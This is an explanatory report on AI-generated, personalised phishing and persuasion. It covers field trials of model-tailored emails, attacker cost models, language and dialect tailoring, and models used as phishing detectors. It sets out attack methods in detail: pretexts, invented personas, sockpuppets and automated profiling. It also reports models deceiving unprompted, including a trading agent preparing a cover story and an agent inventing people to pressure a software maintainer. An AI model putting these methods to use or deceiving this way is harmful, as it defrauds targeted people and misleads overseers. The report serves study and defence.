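# AI agents tailoring language and identity to persuade specific people

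## What can be tailored to a target, and what counts as unprompted

Tailoring a message means choosing its content, language, cultural references or apparent sender based on who will receive it. Advertisers, doctors, political campaigners and fraudsters have done it for decades. It used to be slow because someone had to research each recipient and write to them separately. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can now do much of the research and writing.

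An agent is a language model that works through many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, email or code. It can look a person up, decide how to approach them and write to them before any human reads the message. If the message deceives, it matters both how well the deception works and whether the operator (the human who set the task) or the model decided on it.

### Terms from fraud and security

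Social engineering is deceiving a person into acting against their interest, as opposed to breaking into a machine. Official definitions are often narrower. The entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms mostly concerns tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, though one version also covers fraud and unauthorised access. A broader definition is more useful for AI agents, because an agent may try to get a person's approval or money rather than a secret.

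Phishing is a form of social engineering in which the sender of a message tries to get the recipient to click, reply, pay or give up information. In one definition under NIST's *phishing* entry, the perpetrator "masquerades as a legitimate business or reputable person". Generic phishing sends the same text to many people, while spear phishing is written for one named person using facts about them. Researchers usually measure success by the click rate, the share of recipients who follow the link.

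Every such message needs a pretext, an invented reason for its request. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on phishing text generated by language models, separates the pretext from the requested action, the cues that push the reader to comply, and the link or other means of complying. In a fake notice from a payment company, the pretext is that the account has been suspended, the action is verifying it, and the cue is a thirty-minute deadline. An attacker can tailor the pretext closely to one person and leave the other parts as crude as in any mass mailing.

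A persona is an invented identity, with a name, a background and a manner of writing, that the sender presents as a real person. A sockpuppet is a second account that the sender uses to support the first while posing as an independent person.

### Four choices about one recipient

Health communication researchers developed much of the vocabulary of tailoring, for honest purposes. A trial protocol, *Cultural tailoring for the promotion of Hepatitis B screening in Turkish Dutch*, uses "tailoring" only for information meant for one specific person and based on characteristics unique to that person. *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* contrasts this with targeting, which addresses a subgroup. A single message often mixes the two. A fraudster may write in Finnish because one woman speaks it. Millions of other people speak it too, but the choice still counts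 as tailoring in the wider sense because the fraudster made it with her in mind.

Suppose an attacker wants Hanna Virtanen, an invented payroll officer at an invented Finnish water company, to open a link.

The attacker starts with facts about Hanna. A web search turns up her job title, a talk she gave about the company's move to new payroll software, and the name of a colleague who spoke alongside her. The attacker builds the pretext on the software change because she will expect messages about it. Two papers grade this kind of personalisation. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes messages with little or no personalisation, messages that reflect where and what a person studies or works on, and "hyper-personalized" messages that draw on current projects, specific interests and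 collaborators. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses four cumulative levels, which start with the workplace and add name and job title, then responsibilities, then a coworker and a shared project. The attacker's facts about Hanna reach the deepest level on both scales.

An attacker can also tailor the language and register of a message. Register is the degree of formality, warmth and length that suits a relationship. For example, the attacker might write in Finnish rather than English, use first names and keep the message short, as people who deal with each other at work might. An attacker who gets the facts right may still misjudge the register. One participant in the study by Francia and colleagues distrusted a greeting because it was "way too white collar" for the people they dealt with.

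Cultural references draw on what members of a group share and outsiders may miss. *Smart Walk*, an exercise programme for African American women, used both surface and deep tailoring. The surface tailoring included pictures of African American women exercising and a presenter from the local community. The deep tailoring addressed norms and values, including an ethic of care and concerns about hair. An English message translated for Hanna would contain neither kind. Mentioning the Midsummer holiday would add surface tailoring. Appealing to her duty to settle everyone's holiday pay before the July break would go deeper, because it relies on what she and her colleagues expect of each other.

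Last, the attacker chooses whether to pose as the colleague, a department, or a stranger with a plausible job. Here the attacker invents a consultant at the software supplier, whom Hanna would not expect to know, and has the consultant mention the colleague. If Hanna hesitates, the attacker can add a sockpuppet, a payroll officer at another town's utility who reports that the change went smoothly.

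Recipients notice several of these features separately. Francia and colleagues asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge emails openly presented as simulated phishing and to explain their judgements. Of 701 usable explanations, 46.4 percent mentioned how well the message fitted the person's work, the same share (with some overlap) mentioned tone and style, and 20.7 percent mentioned the sender. Cultural references had no category of their own. The closest were comments on office custom, such as one participant's view that a casual tone was typical of the workplace. The case for treating culture separately therefore rests mainly on the health research, where designers vary it on purpose.

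### Fluency, argument and courtesy

A message can be fluent without being tailored to anyone. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a phishing exercise among the staff of a German university. In one of the generic conditions, 1,735 people received the same invitation to a survey on internal communication, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in English and German. Of these, 3.7 percent clicked, compared with 10.0 percent for emails that models had tailored to each recipient. An email used by Heiding and colleagues is harder to classify. Human experts wrote it to offer interdisciplinary research work and sent it unchanged to everyone in a group of about 25. Heiding and colleagues call this semi-personalised, but health communication researchers would call it targeting.

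Tailoring is different from persuading with good arguments. A sound argument for hepatitis screening stays sound when another person reads it. A message is not tailored if the sender would have written the same thing to someone else. Francia and colleagues likewise separate the depth of personal information from persuasion strategies such as authority, urgency or reward. A message can press hard without using any personal facts, or use many and stay calm. Leading with the sound argument that matters most to a particular reader is still tailoring, though it may be entirely honest.

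Ordinary courtesy also passes the swap test. If Hanna writes to a company's chatbot in Finnish and it answers in Finnish, the reply depends on who she is, but she knows it is a company's chatbot and can change the language herself. Tailoring can go much further than courtesy without any fraud, as in *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads* (Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson, 2026). The researchers used ChatGPT and a video tool to make advertisements for Somali American adolescents. Somali American advisers reviewed the scripts and chose how the characters looked and sounded. The advertisements promoted a real online programme about food advertising, and 230 adolescents took part in the study.

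Tailoring therefore becomes deceptive only when it helps to give the recipient a false belief about who is writing, why, or what will follow from complying. Heiding and colleagues say that only the sender's intentions separate a good phishing email from a legitimate one. That is fair as a claim about wording, and it explains why the text of a message so rarely shows whether it is deceptive. But it goes too far when the sender is invented. Hanna's consultant does not exist, so a message presented as coming from that consultant is false whatever the attacker intends.

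### The stages of a campaign and what became cheap

An automated campaign collects public information about its targets, builds a profile of each person, chooses a sender, writes and sends the message, and handles any reply. Czybik and colleagues automated the steps up to and including writing the message. Their system started with an email address and searched the web. Language models then extracted the passages about the right person, summarised them, picked the most suitable of several prepared sender identities and wrote the email.

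Automation saves most of the time and money it takes to tailor an email by hand. When Heiding and colleagues did the work themselves for four targets, they spent about 23 minutes per person on research and 10 on writing. At the average US hourly wage used elsewhere in their paper, that comes to about $19 per email, while their automated version cost roughly four cents. Czybik and colleagues limited their human author to five minutes of research and two of writing per email, and 100 emails took nearly 12 hours. Their models handled 4,010 people in about 50 hours on a single graphics processor, for less than three cents each.

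Most of that saving comes from automating the reading. In Czybik's study, the models spent nearly 30 of the 50 hours on extracting and profiling, and 11 on writing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) put the cost of generating an email from social media data at 0.2 to 0.4 cents with GPT-4o and under one cent with the most expensive model tested. Fluent text was already cheap to copy, but paying someone to read about each target and decide what to use was expensive.

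Tailoring a message requires information about the target. Czybik and colleagues found public information for only 51.8 percent of the university's 7,741 employees, so the rest could receive only generic messages. The tool that Heiding and colleagues built produced accurate and useful profiles in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent, but participants had made this easier by supplying their affiliation and field when they signed up.

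Sending emails has changed much less. Spam filters block internet domains that send too much mail, so an attacker has to keep buying new ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this costs about one cent per email, which language models do not reduce.

Automating replies may turn out to save the most work. Both studies counted clicks and did not follow a deception through a long exchange. In romance-baiting, the criminal builds an emotional bond with the victim and then steers them towards a fake investment, and most of the work is in the conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) divides the scam into hook, line and sinker, and notes that criminals spend weeks or months winning the victim's trust before they start extracting serious money. Automation would appeal to criminal groups because the conversations are text, and because keeping them going takes many people, housed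 in premises that police can raid.

### Three grades of instruction

In the phishing studies above, humans told the model to deceive people, and it did. This is evidence of what models can do, but little evidence of what they would do unasked. Judging that requires looking at the instructions they were given.

Some false statements are excluded before grading because they are errors. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes misleading output that arises as a side effect of training from output that a model selects to advance an objective, and notes that the two can look identical. Czybik and colleagues found that their models occasionally conflated people with similar names. If an email credits Hanna with someone else's conference talk for this reason, the false statement is an error that better calibration may fix.

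The remaining cases of deception fall into three grades. Deception is *ordered* when the operator asks for it, for example by requesting a phishing email. It is *incentivised* when the operator only sets a goal that deception would serve. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which a model managed a stock portfolio. A manager pressed it to improve results, and it received an insider tip. When it later had to report on its trading, it sometimes reasoned that it could not admit to using the tip and prepared a cover story. Nobody had told it to lie, but the researchers had built a situation in which lying was useful. Deception is *uncalled-for* when nothing in the task gives the agent a reason to deceive.

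Tailoring is unprompted when neither the instructions nor the operator asked for it and the model chose it as a means to its task. It can occur in both incentivised and uncalled-for deception. The uncalled-for cases reveal more about the model, because the set-up explains less of the behaviour.

There is some evidence that instructed and spontaneous deception also differ inside a model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports tests on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on spontaneous deception recognised instructed deception almost perfectly, while probes trained on instructed deception did less well on spontaneous deception. The internal directions associated with the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and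 chance would give 0.011, so they overlap only partly. This is one model from 2024, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detector trained on instructed deception will catch spontaneous deception.

Some real cases are only partly prompted. Francia and colleagues told GPT-4o to write phishing emails and did not specify a sender. In 1,178 of the 1,436 messages, the model wrote as a named individual it had invented. It sometimes had a coworker's name but never posed as that person. The researchers plainly ordered the deception, but the model chose to invent the senders. Because a phishing email has to come from somebody, that choice is evidence of the model's writing habits but very weak evidence of any readiness to deceive.

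It is harder to distinguish incentivised deception from uncalled-for deception. Suppose an operator tells an agent to get a signed form back from Hanna by Friday, and when she does not answer, the agent writes again as an auditor who does not exist. The deception is incentivised because the goal depended on getting a person to act. Now suppose the task was only to reconcile some payroll figures, and the agent invents the same auditor to obtain a missing record that it could have requested honestly. That deception is uncalled-for, even though it helped to finish the job. The judgement is less certain if the agent had no honest way to get what it needed, or if the task was already somewhat adversarial. Both doubts apply to the July 2026 case in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, where an agent on a hacking test invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer (the person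 who decides which changes enter a project). Nobody had told the agent to deceive, but nobody had told it to avoid social engineering either.

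## Phishing emails built on personal details

Phishing experiments are the best evidence of how much personal details help an AI agent deceive someone, although in all of them the researchers ordered the deception rather than the agent choosing it unprompted. In every field trial described here, people clicked more often on emails that models had tailored than on generic ones. The click rate for tailored emails ranged from less than double to almost eight times the rate for generic ones. It varied partly because the researchers recruited different people and used different generic emails for comparison.

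### A trial with 7,700 university employees

Czybik and colleagues ran the largest trial at TU Braunschweig, as part of the university's regular phishing training. A week before the first email, staff were told that an exercise was coming, but not when. They were also told to delete suspicious messages without clicking any links, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. The emails arrived over two weeks, and anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining the training.

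The researchers ran small open models on their own hardware, and the models built each profile from the first five web results for an employee's email address. Most employees with such results got an email the models had tailored to them, typically a conference invitation, an offer of collaboration or a similar academic message. For 100 of them, picked at random, a senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote the email by hand, using the same information and the same invented senders. Everyone else, including all those without search results, received one of two generic emails, either a password-reset notice for the university's file-sharing service written by a person or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

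| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper reports a 10.0 percent click rate for the emails tailored by models, dividing clicks by the 3,310 emails sent. Its other rates divide by emails delivered, which would make this one 10.4 percent.

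Accounts of the trial also differ on how much tailoring helped. The paper's factor of 2.74 matches a calculation that counts the handwritten emails as tailored too. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives a factor of 2.4, which is 10.0 divided by 4.1. For the model-written emails alone, the factor over generic phishing is 2.6.

All three figures overstate the effect because the groups differed. About 85 percent of the generic emails went to people with no search results, who clicked less on generic phishing (3.6 percent) than people with search results did (5.9 percent). The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people who did have search results, and 32 of the 547 who received them clicked. Compared with that group, tailoring multiplied the click rate by 1.8 (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 2.5).

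Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the personal details, because the tailored emails also differed in topic and sender. The password notice resembled emails from earlier training at the university, so some staff may have recognised it. One well-chosen conference invitation, sent unchanged to everyone, might have achieved part of the same gain, but the trial did not test this.

Longer profiles did not make the tailored emails more effective. Among people with short or medium profiles, 12.4 percent clicked on tailored emails, about twice their rate for generic ones. Among people with the longest profiles, 6.3 percent clicked on tailored emails and 5.5 percent on generic ones. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased more and drifted off topic when they had more material. Their measurements are consistent with this, but the differences are small: the typical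 email reused 17 percent of the words in a long profile and 18 percent of those in a shorter one. People with long public profiles may also receive more unsolicited invitations and trust them less.

The emails a person wrote by hand, with seven minutes per target, had a much higher click rate than the automated ones. Only 99 of the handwritten emails were delivered, so the confidence interval for their click rate is wide, from 17 to 34 percent, but it lies entirely above the models' interval of 9 to 11 percent. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and could run on a single graphics processor. Stronger models might close much of the gap. In a small test with consenting volunteers, the researchers found that ChatGPT produced better profiles than their local models, but they did not measure clicks.

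Each automated email cost about three cents, mostly for renting a graphics processor. The rental came to an estimated $100 in total, and web searches added $20.

### A trial with 101 volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported much higher click rates in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), the journal version of their 2024 paper. They recruited volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, offering a $5 gift card or donation. Volunteers agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not mention phishing or click tracking until afterwards.

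The researchers then randomly assigned each volunteer to one of four groups. The control group received an adapted spam email about a research workshop. A second group received an email, written by human experts, that offered research work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails for the other two groups from automatically gathered profiles, and a person checked the emails for one of those groups before they were sent. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

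| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human check | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

These intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small groups. For a click rate *p* among *n* people, with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the limits are

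(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For the fully automated emails, *p* is 14/26 and *n* is 26, which gives 0.53 ± 0.18.

The trial leaves little doubt that the tailored emails beat the spam, with a difference of 42 percentage points (interval 17 to 61). The trial is much weaker evidence that AI matches human experts. Their rates are nearly identical, but the data are also consistent with a true difference of about 26 points in either direction.

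The experts had also written a single email for their whole group, whereas Czybik's researcher wrote a separate one for each person. The two trials' results on whether humans still do better are therefore compatible. Heiding and colleagues showed that automated individual tailoring can do about as well as one good email written for a fairly uniform group, and Czybik and colleagues showed that small models did worse than an expert who tailored each email.

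A formatting mistake makes the experts' click rate even less certain. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link covered a large block of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The sample is too small to show that the mistake increased clicks, but without those 11 emails the rate would have been 38 percent.

Human checking made no detectable difference. The researchers edited the text of 48 percent of the checked emails, mostly by changing a word or two. This took under three minutes per email, including corrections to the profiles.

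### Which details help

Francia and colleagues varied the amount of personal information more systematically, using four levels of personalisation. They had 180 US workers rate up to eight emails each, two at each level, for 1,436 ratings in all. The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9 percent at the lowest level to 43.0 percent at the highest, with both middle levels at about 36 percent.

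The researchers estimate that each extra level raised the odds of choosing to click by 28 percent, with an interval of 13 to 46 percent. Odds are the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking, so the share of people who would click did not itself rise by 28 percent. Across all three steps, that share rose by 11 percentage points.

Participants said they would click on 47.3 percent of emails from a named person who mentioned the recipient's coworker, compared with 35.1 percent of emails from other named people and 31.0 percent of those from a department or organisation. But all 300 emails with a coworker mention were at the highest level, so they also contained the most other details. The other 58 emails at that level are a fairer comparison, and the published percentages imply that participants would click on about 12 of them, or 21 percent. This supports the idea that the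 coworker mention helped, but GPT-4o chose the senders and the researchers sorted them into types afterwards. A firm answer would require assigning senders at random.

The survey measured stated intentions rather than clicks. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, the links did not work, and the survey did not offer ignoring the email as an option. They still said they would open the link in 36.9 percent of cases, which can hardly reflect how they would treat known phishing at work. The survey is useful for comparing emails with one another, but not for predicting click rates.

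Personal details can also backfire. A third of the comments participants made about them were negative, often because a detail was wrong. One person who received an email about lesson plans wrote, "I don't do lesson plans". In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, by contrast, people tended to be less suspicious of the model-written emails they rated as more personal (a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails).

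*Artificial Scams*, Maroni's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, tested which errors matter when people receive real emails. Given an email address, Maroni's system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to find social media profiles, choose a topic and write the email. Eight of 28 students clicked on the tailored emails, while one of 27 clicked on a generic one. The students were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The first group had signed up through a form in cybersecurity and machine learning courses, and the second came from a list supplied by the university's IT department.

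Seven of the 14 students who received an email on a relevant topic clicked, compared with one of the 14 whose topic was generic or irrelevant. None of the five students addressed by the wrong name clicked. Maroni concludes that a correct name is necessary, but five people are too few to establish that. Even if the name made no difference, there would be about a one in six chance that none of the five clicked. The evidence that the topic matters is stronger, though students who received a relevant topic may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they posted online.

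Brachten (2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested AI-written phishing emails in a professional services firm. Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual, perhaps because very personal emails made some recipients suspicious.

These results suggest that how well an email fits the recipient's work or interests matters more than how many personal facts it contains. That would explain why one expert email worked so well on a group of students and researchers, and why long profiles did not help Czybik's models.

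### Why one trial found 54 percent and another 10

Click rates vary greatly between studies, even for generic emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier study from Heiding's group, sent emails to 112 recruited participants and reported click rates of 19 to 28 percent for the generic ones.

| Study | Recipients | Generic | Written by AI | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
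| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 staff, warned in advance | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 volunteers expecting marketing | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Maroni | 56 students | 4% | 29% | not tested |
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 volunteers | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |

Recruitment and consent probably explain much of the difference between 54 and 10 percent. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails based on their interests, so a message about research in their field was roughly what they expected. Czybik's recipients had not volunteered. They had already had phishing training, and the university had just told them not to click. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them.

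Heiding's system also had stronger models and better information to start from. Its volunteers had supplied their affiliation and field, while Czybik's system had only an email address to search with.

Small groups make the rates uncertain but cannot explain the whole gap. Even the lower end of the interval for Heiding's automated emails, 35 percent, is more than three times Czybik's rate.

Email filtering cannot explain Heiding's higher click rates either. TU Braunschweig exempted the training emails from its spam filter, while Heiding's emails had to pass ordinary commercial filters, which would have lowered the click rates if they had any effect.

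The choice of control email affects how impressive the 54 percent looks, though not the figure itself. Heiding and colleagues started from real spam and toned it down until email providers accepted it, and the final version still asked recipients to pay for a workshop. A more attractive generic email would have made the advantage of tailoring smaller. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports that 19,341 employees received 192,840 simulated phishing emails, made without language models, between 2016 and 2020. They clicked on 12.5 percent of them, a higher rate than Czybik's tailored emails achieved.

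None of these studies varied recruitment, warnings and model quality separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Czybik's figures are the better guide to an attack on the staff of a large organisation, while Heiding's are more relevant to people who already expect emails from strangers, such as job seekers. Neither trial focused on older people, whom Reuters tested in 2025.

### What tailoring adds for 10,000 recipients

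If an attacker emailed 10,000 people with some public information online, a generic email would get about 585 clicks and an automatically tailored one about 1,039, at the rates Czybik and colleagues found among such people. Tailoring would add 454 clicks, an increase of 4.5 percentage points, or 78 percent. At Heiding's rates, the same number of emails would get about 1,150 clicks without tailoring and 5,380 with it.

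An attacker gains nothing from a click alone. The expected profit per message is

click rate × later success × value − cost,

where later success is the share of clicks that end in a gain for the attacker and value is the average size of that gain.

Heiding and colleagues value a successful phishing attack at $136, based on industry estimates. They found no credible figures for how often a click leads to a successful attack, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, with a low estimate of 0.6 percent, a middle one of 2.35 percent and a high one of 7.9 percent. At the middle rate, a click is worth $3.20 on average.

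The table combines these figures with Czybik's click rates to compare the three methods' expected profit per 1,000 messages. Mass mail costs about one cent per message, which pays for internet domains. Automated tailoring costs four cents, including three for generating the email. Writing a message by hand takes seven minutes, which brings the cost to 27 cents at the global average hourly wage in Heiding's model ($2.25) or $4.04 at the US average ($34.55).

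| Later success | Mass mail | Automated tailoring | Handwritten, $2.25 an hour | Handwritten, $34.55 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $38 | $45 | −$75 | −$3,843 |
| 2.35% | $177 | $292 | $502 | −$3,266 |
| 7.9% | $619 | $1,076 | $2,332 | −$1,436 |

Automated tailoring is more profitable than mass mail once a click is worth more than about 66 cents, because the extra clicks then pay for the extra three cents per message. It is more profitable than writing each email by hand as long as a click is worth less than $1.68 at the lower wage or about $29 at the higher one. With the middle estimate for later success, writing by hand is more profitable only if the writer earns less than about $4 an hour, and few people with the skills of Czybik's senior researcher would work for that.

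Automation therefore suits large campaigns against ordinary targets, especially since writing to 10,000 people by hand would take nearly 1,170 hours. Writing emails by hand still makes sense when a single click could be worth a lot, as with Hanna Virtanen, the invented payroll officer, who might be able to redirect a whole company's wages.

The attacker must also build or obtain the software. Heiding and colleagues put the development cost at $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time. They calculate that an attacker would recover this after 9,878 targets, assuming their middle estimate, the lower wage and the 54 percent click rate. With Czybik's 10.4 percent in the same model, the number rises to about 66,000, and with the low estimate for later success the attacker never recovers the cost. Heiding and colleagues' estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable also relies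 on the 54 percent click rate. They also count 30 minutes of work for each expert email, although the whole group received the same text. They expect that such a text would not work on a larger and more varied audience, which is plausible but untested.

The weakest part of any such model is its estimate of how often a click leads to a successful attack. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, people entered a password or other credentials in response to 3.0 percent of the emails that asked for them. This suggests that roughly a quarter of clicks lead to stolen credentials, though the click rate and the credential rate cover different sets of campaigns. That share is ten times Heiding's middle estimate, but an attacker still has to turn a stolen password into money.

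The table also assumes that clicks lead to success equally often for every kind of email. Brachten's result is a reason to doubt that. With the middle estimate, mass mail would be just as profitable as tailored mail if clicks on tailored emails led to success about a third less often than clicks on generic ones.

### Language models as phishing detectors

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise phishing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender, subject and text of 381 emails (363 phishing and 18 legitimate) and asked how likely each email was to be suspicious. Claude flagged 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. It caught all 51 emails that it had written itself for the trial. GPT-4o caught only 15 percent of those 51 and wrongly flagged two legitimate emails.

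The ten phishing emails Claude missed were all ordinary ones, mostly from public collections, so it was better at spotting tailored emails. One reason may be that it often cited the sender's address, a clue that would help less if the attacker wrote from a colleague's hacked account.

In a smaller test with 20 emails, five models caught more phishing when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked what its purpose was. For Mistral's model, asking about suspicion also produced many false alarms.

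Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18 percent. Even a very low rate would matter, because most emails are legitimate. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 percent of all emails are phishing. Of 10,000 emails, 100 would then be phishing, and a detector as good as Claude would catch about 97 of them. If it also flagged 1 percent of the legitimate emails, it would raise 99 false alarms, and about half of its warnings would be wrong.

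Screening emails with a model is affordable, at an estimated $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails for models available in 2025. Existing filters could be much better. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of the 3,949 phishing emails that Czybik and colleagues ran through it.

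## Writing in the target's language and culture

None of the phishing trials described so far compared a message in the recipient's first language with the same message in another. Studies that made this comparison mostly found that people comply more often when the message is in their first language. For one email to a government workforce, the rate was more than twice as high. Using the recipient's dialect is riskier, as speakers of African American English trusted an AI slightly less when it used theirs. No experiment appears to have separated the effect of cultural references from that of fluent writing.

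### What a model has to get right

To translate a message, a model needs vocabulary, grammar and the wording native speakers would choose. It tends to do worse in languages that make up little of its training data. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) cites a test in which Llama-2-7b, a small open model from 2023, correctly defined 42 of 100 Spanish words and used only three correctly in context. GPT-4, a much stronger model from the same year, scored 84 percent on a broad knowledge test in Spanish and 85.5 percent in English. The problem is more likely to persist in languages with little text online.

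The right register depends on who is writing to whom, so a correct translation can still sound rude. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) examines how a model translated five English emails into Japanese. Japanese writers often avoid naming the person they are addressing, and may apologise or play down their own experience before asking for something. A literal translation of a brisk English request would leave out these courtesies.

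Persian speakers practise *taarof*, a ritual politeness in which people often do not mean what they say. If someone waves away payment, an Iranian knows to insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (2025) reports that five models made systematic errors in a test of 450 role-play scenarios involving taarof. Standard measures of politeness did not capture these norms, so a message can score as polite and still be wrong for an Iranian reader.

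To use a dialect well, a model must also judge whether this sender would use it with this reader on this subject.

To get cultural references right, a writer has to know facts about a place or group, such as when people celebrate a holiday, which office handles taxes, how staff address a superior, and which phrases mark someone as a member of a political movement. Suppose the attacker's email asks Hanna Virtanen, the invented Finnish payroll officer, to confirm some changes before the Thanksgiving weekend. Even if the Finnish is perfect, Hanna might well doubt that the sender lives in Finland, because Finland does not celebrate Thanksgiving.

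*Identifying AI-generated texts and websites* (2026), a notice from Switzerland's national cybersecurity office (NCSC), describes similar mistakes. Models trained mainly on standard German often write "ß", which the Swiss replace with "ss", so it looks especially odd in a message supposedly from a Swiss authority. Scam websites may also display too many Swiss crosses, because the scammer had to tell the model to make the site look Swiss.

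Such instructions do not fully solve the problem. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which covers 12 languages, reports that models give different advice when assigned a cultural persona than when writing in the language itself. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which covers nine languages, telling models how their writing differed from human writing closed part of the gap, but the models were still weak on cultural nuance.

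### The same request in another language

The best field evidence comes from *Language as Lure* (Spero, Seow and colleagues, 2025), a study in an unnamed Melanesian country. The researchers sent one simulated phishing email a month for four months to 2,000 government employees, in either English or the national language, both of which all the employees knew. Two of the emails appeared to come from companies (a delivery firm and an airline), and two were personal requests (to check a budget and to review a church agenda before Sunday's meeting).

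The personal requests got more clicks in the national language than in English. According to the University of Auckland's *How email phishing scams can exploit Pacific culture* (2025), more than 30 percent of recipients clicked on the church email in the national language, more than double the rate for the English version.

The University of Auckland's *Phishers target community-minded Pasifika with AI ‘help scams’* (2025) reports that many participants said they trusted emails in their own language because they assumed scammers would not use it. One believed the email came from "a relative or friend of mine". The researchers also point to a local obligation to help people who share one's language, and to evidence that people respond more emotionally in their first language. The trial cannot separate these explanations. The researchers also do not say that a model wrote the emails, so the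 result is evidence about the effect of language, not about how well models write it.

*Phishing susceptibility rate for multinational organizations*, a master's thesis on the staff of one company, reports that phishing worked better in employees' local language than in English. One reason may be that many people barely read English emails. *Why They Ignore English Emails* (2021) reports a survey of 284 Germans, 276 South Koreans and 302 Japanese. Participants were more likely to ignore English emails without inspecting them carefully, especially if they lacked confidence in English. The Germans and South Koreans generally followed instructions in their own language, also without careful inspection.

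Experiments with model-written text have studied honest persuasion rather than fraud. Biswas and colleagues collected advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund in English and Spanish, written by people, by people with a model's help, or by models alone. Other participants then read an advertisement and divided £1.50 between themselves and the charity. Donations varied very little across the kinds of advertisement. Readers could not reliably tell which advertisements came from a model, but Spanish-speaking women who believed they were reading an AI's work gave substantially less. Models have plenty of Spanish training data, so they might do worse in a language with far less.

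In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) ran an experiment entirely in Hebrew with 200 participants. Participants changed their views on policy questions about as much after an exchange with a model as after one with a person. This is good evidence that models can persuade people in Hebrew, but the experiment does not show whether models are less persuasive in Hebrew than in English, because it tested only one language.

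### Dialect and the risk of sounding like an outsider

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) varied dialect while keeping the task the same. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang in the United States. Each participant watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about them, such as what colour a woman's watch was, with suggestions from what they understood to be an AI. The suggestions were in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other. The researchers used GPT-4 to convert the phrases into the two varieties, and kept only those that at least four of five checkers recognised as the intended variety.

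The table covers the 399 and 406 participants who noticed the difference. It gives effect sizes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggestions | 0.12, favouring standard English | No significant difference |
| Trust | 0.19, favouring standard English | No significant difference |
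| Satisfaction | 0.20, favouring standard English | No significant difference |
| Lower frustration | 0.21, favouring standard English | 0.25, favouring standard English |
| Sense of connection | No significant difference | 0.23, favouring Queer slang |
| Overall preference | 0.44, favouring standard English | No significant difference |

One participant wrote that the AI's African American English "sounds like a joke and not natural". Others felt that it mocked or stereotyped them. The checkers had recognised the dialect, but that was not enough to make it welcome. However, everyone knew they were dealing with an AI, and some objected to an AI talking this way at all. An agent posing as a human speaker of the dialect might do better, though a slip could also do it more harm.

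Listeners' backgrounds matter too. *Talking Like One of Us* (2024) cites an experiment in which the effects of recorded speech in High German, with a Franconian accent and in Franconian dialect depended on whether the participants spoke dialect themselves.

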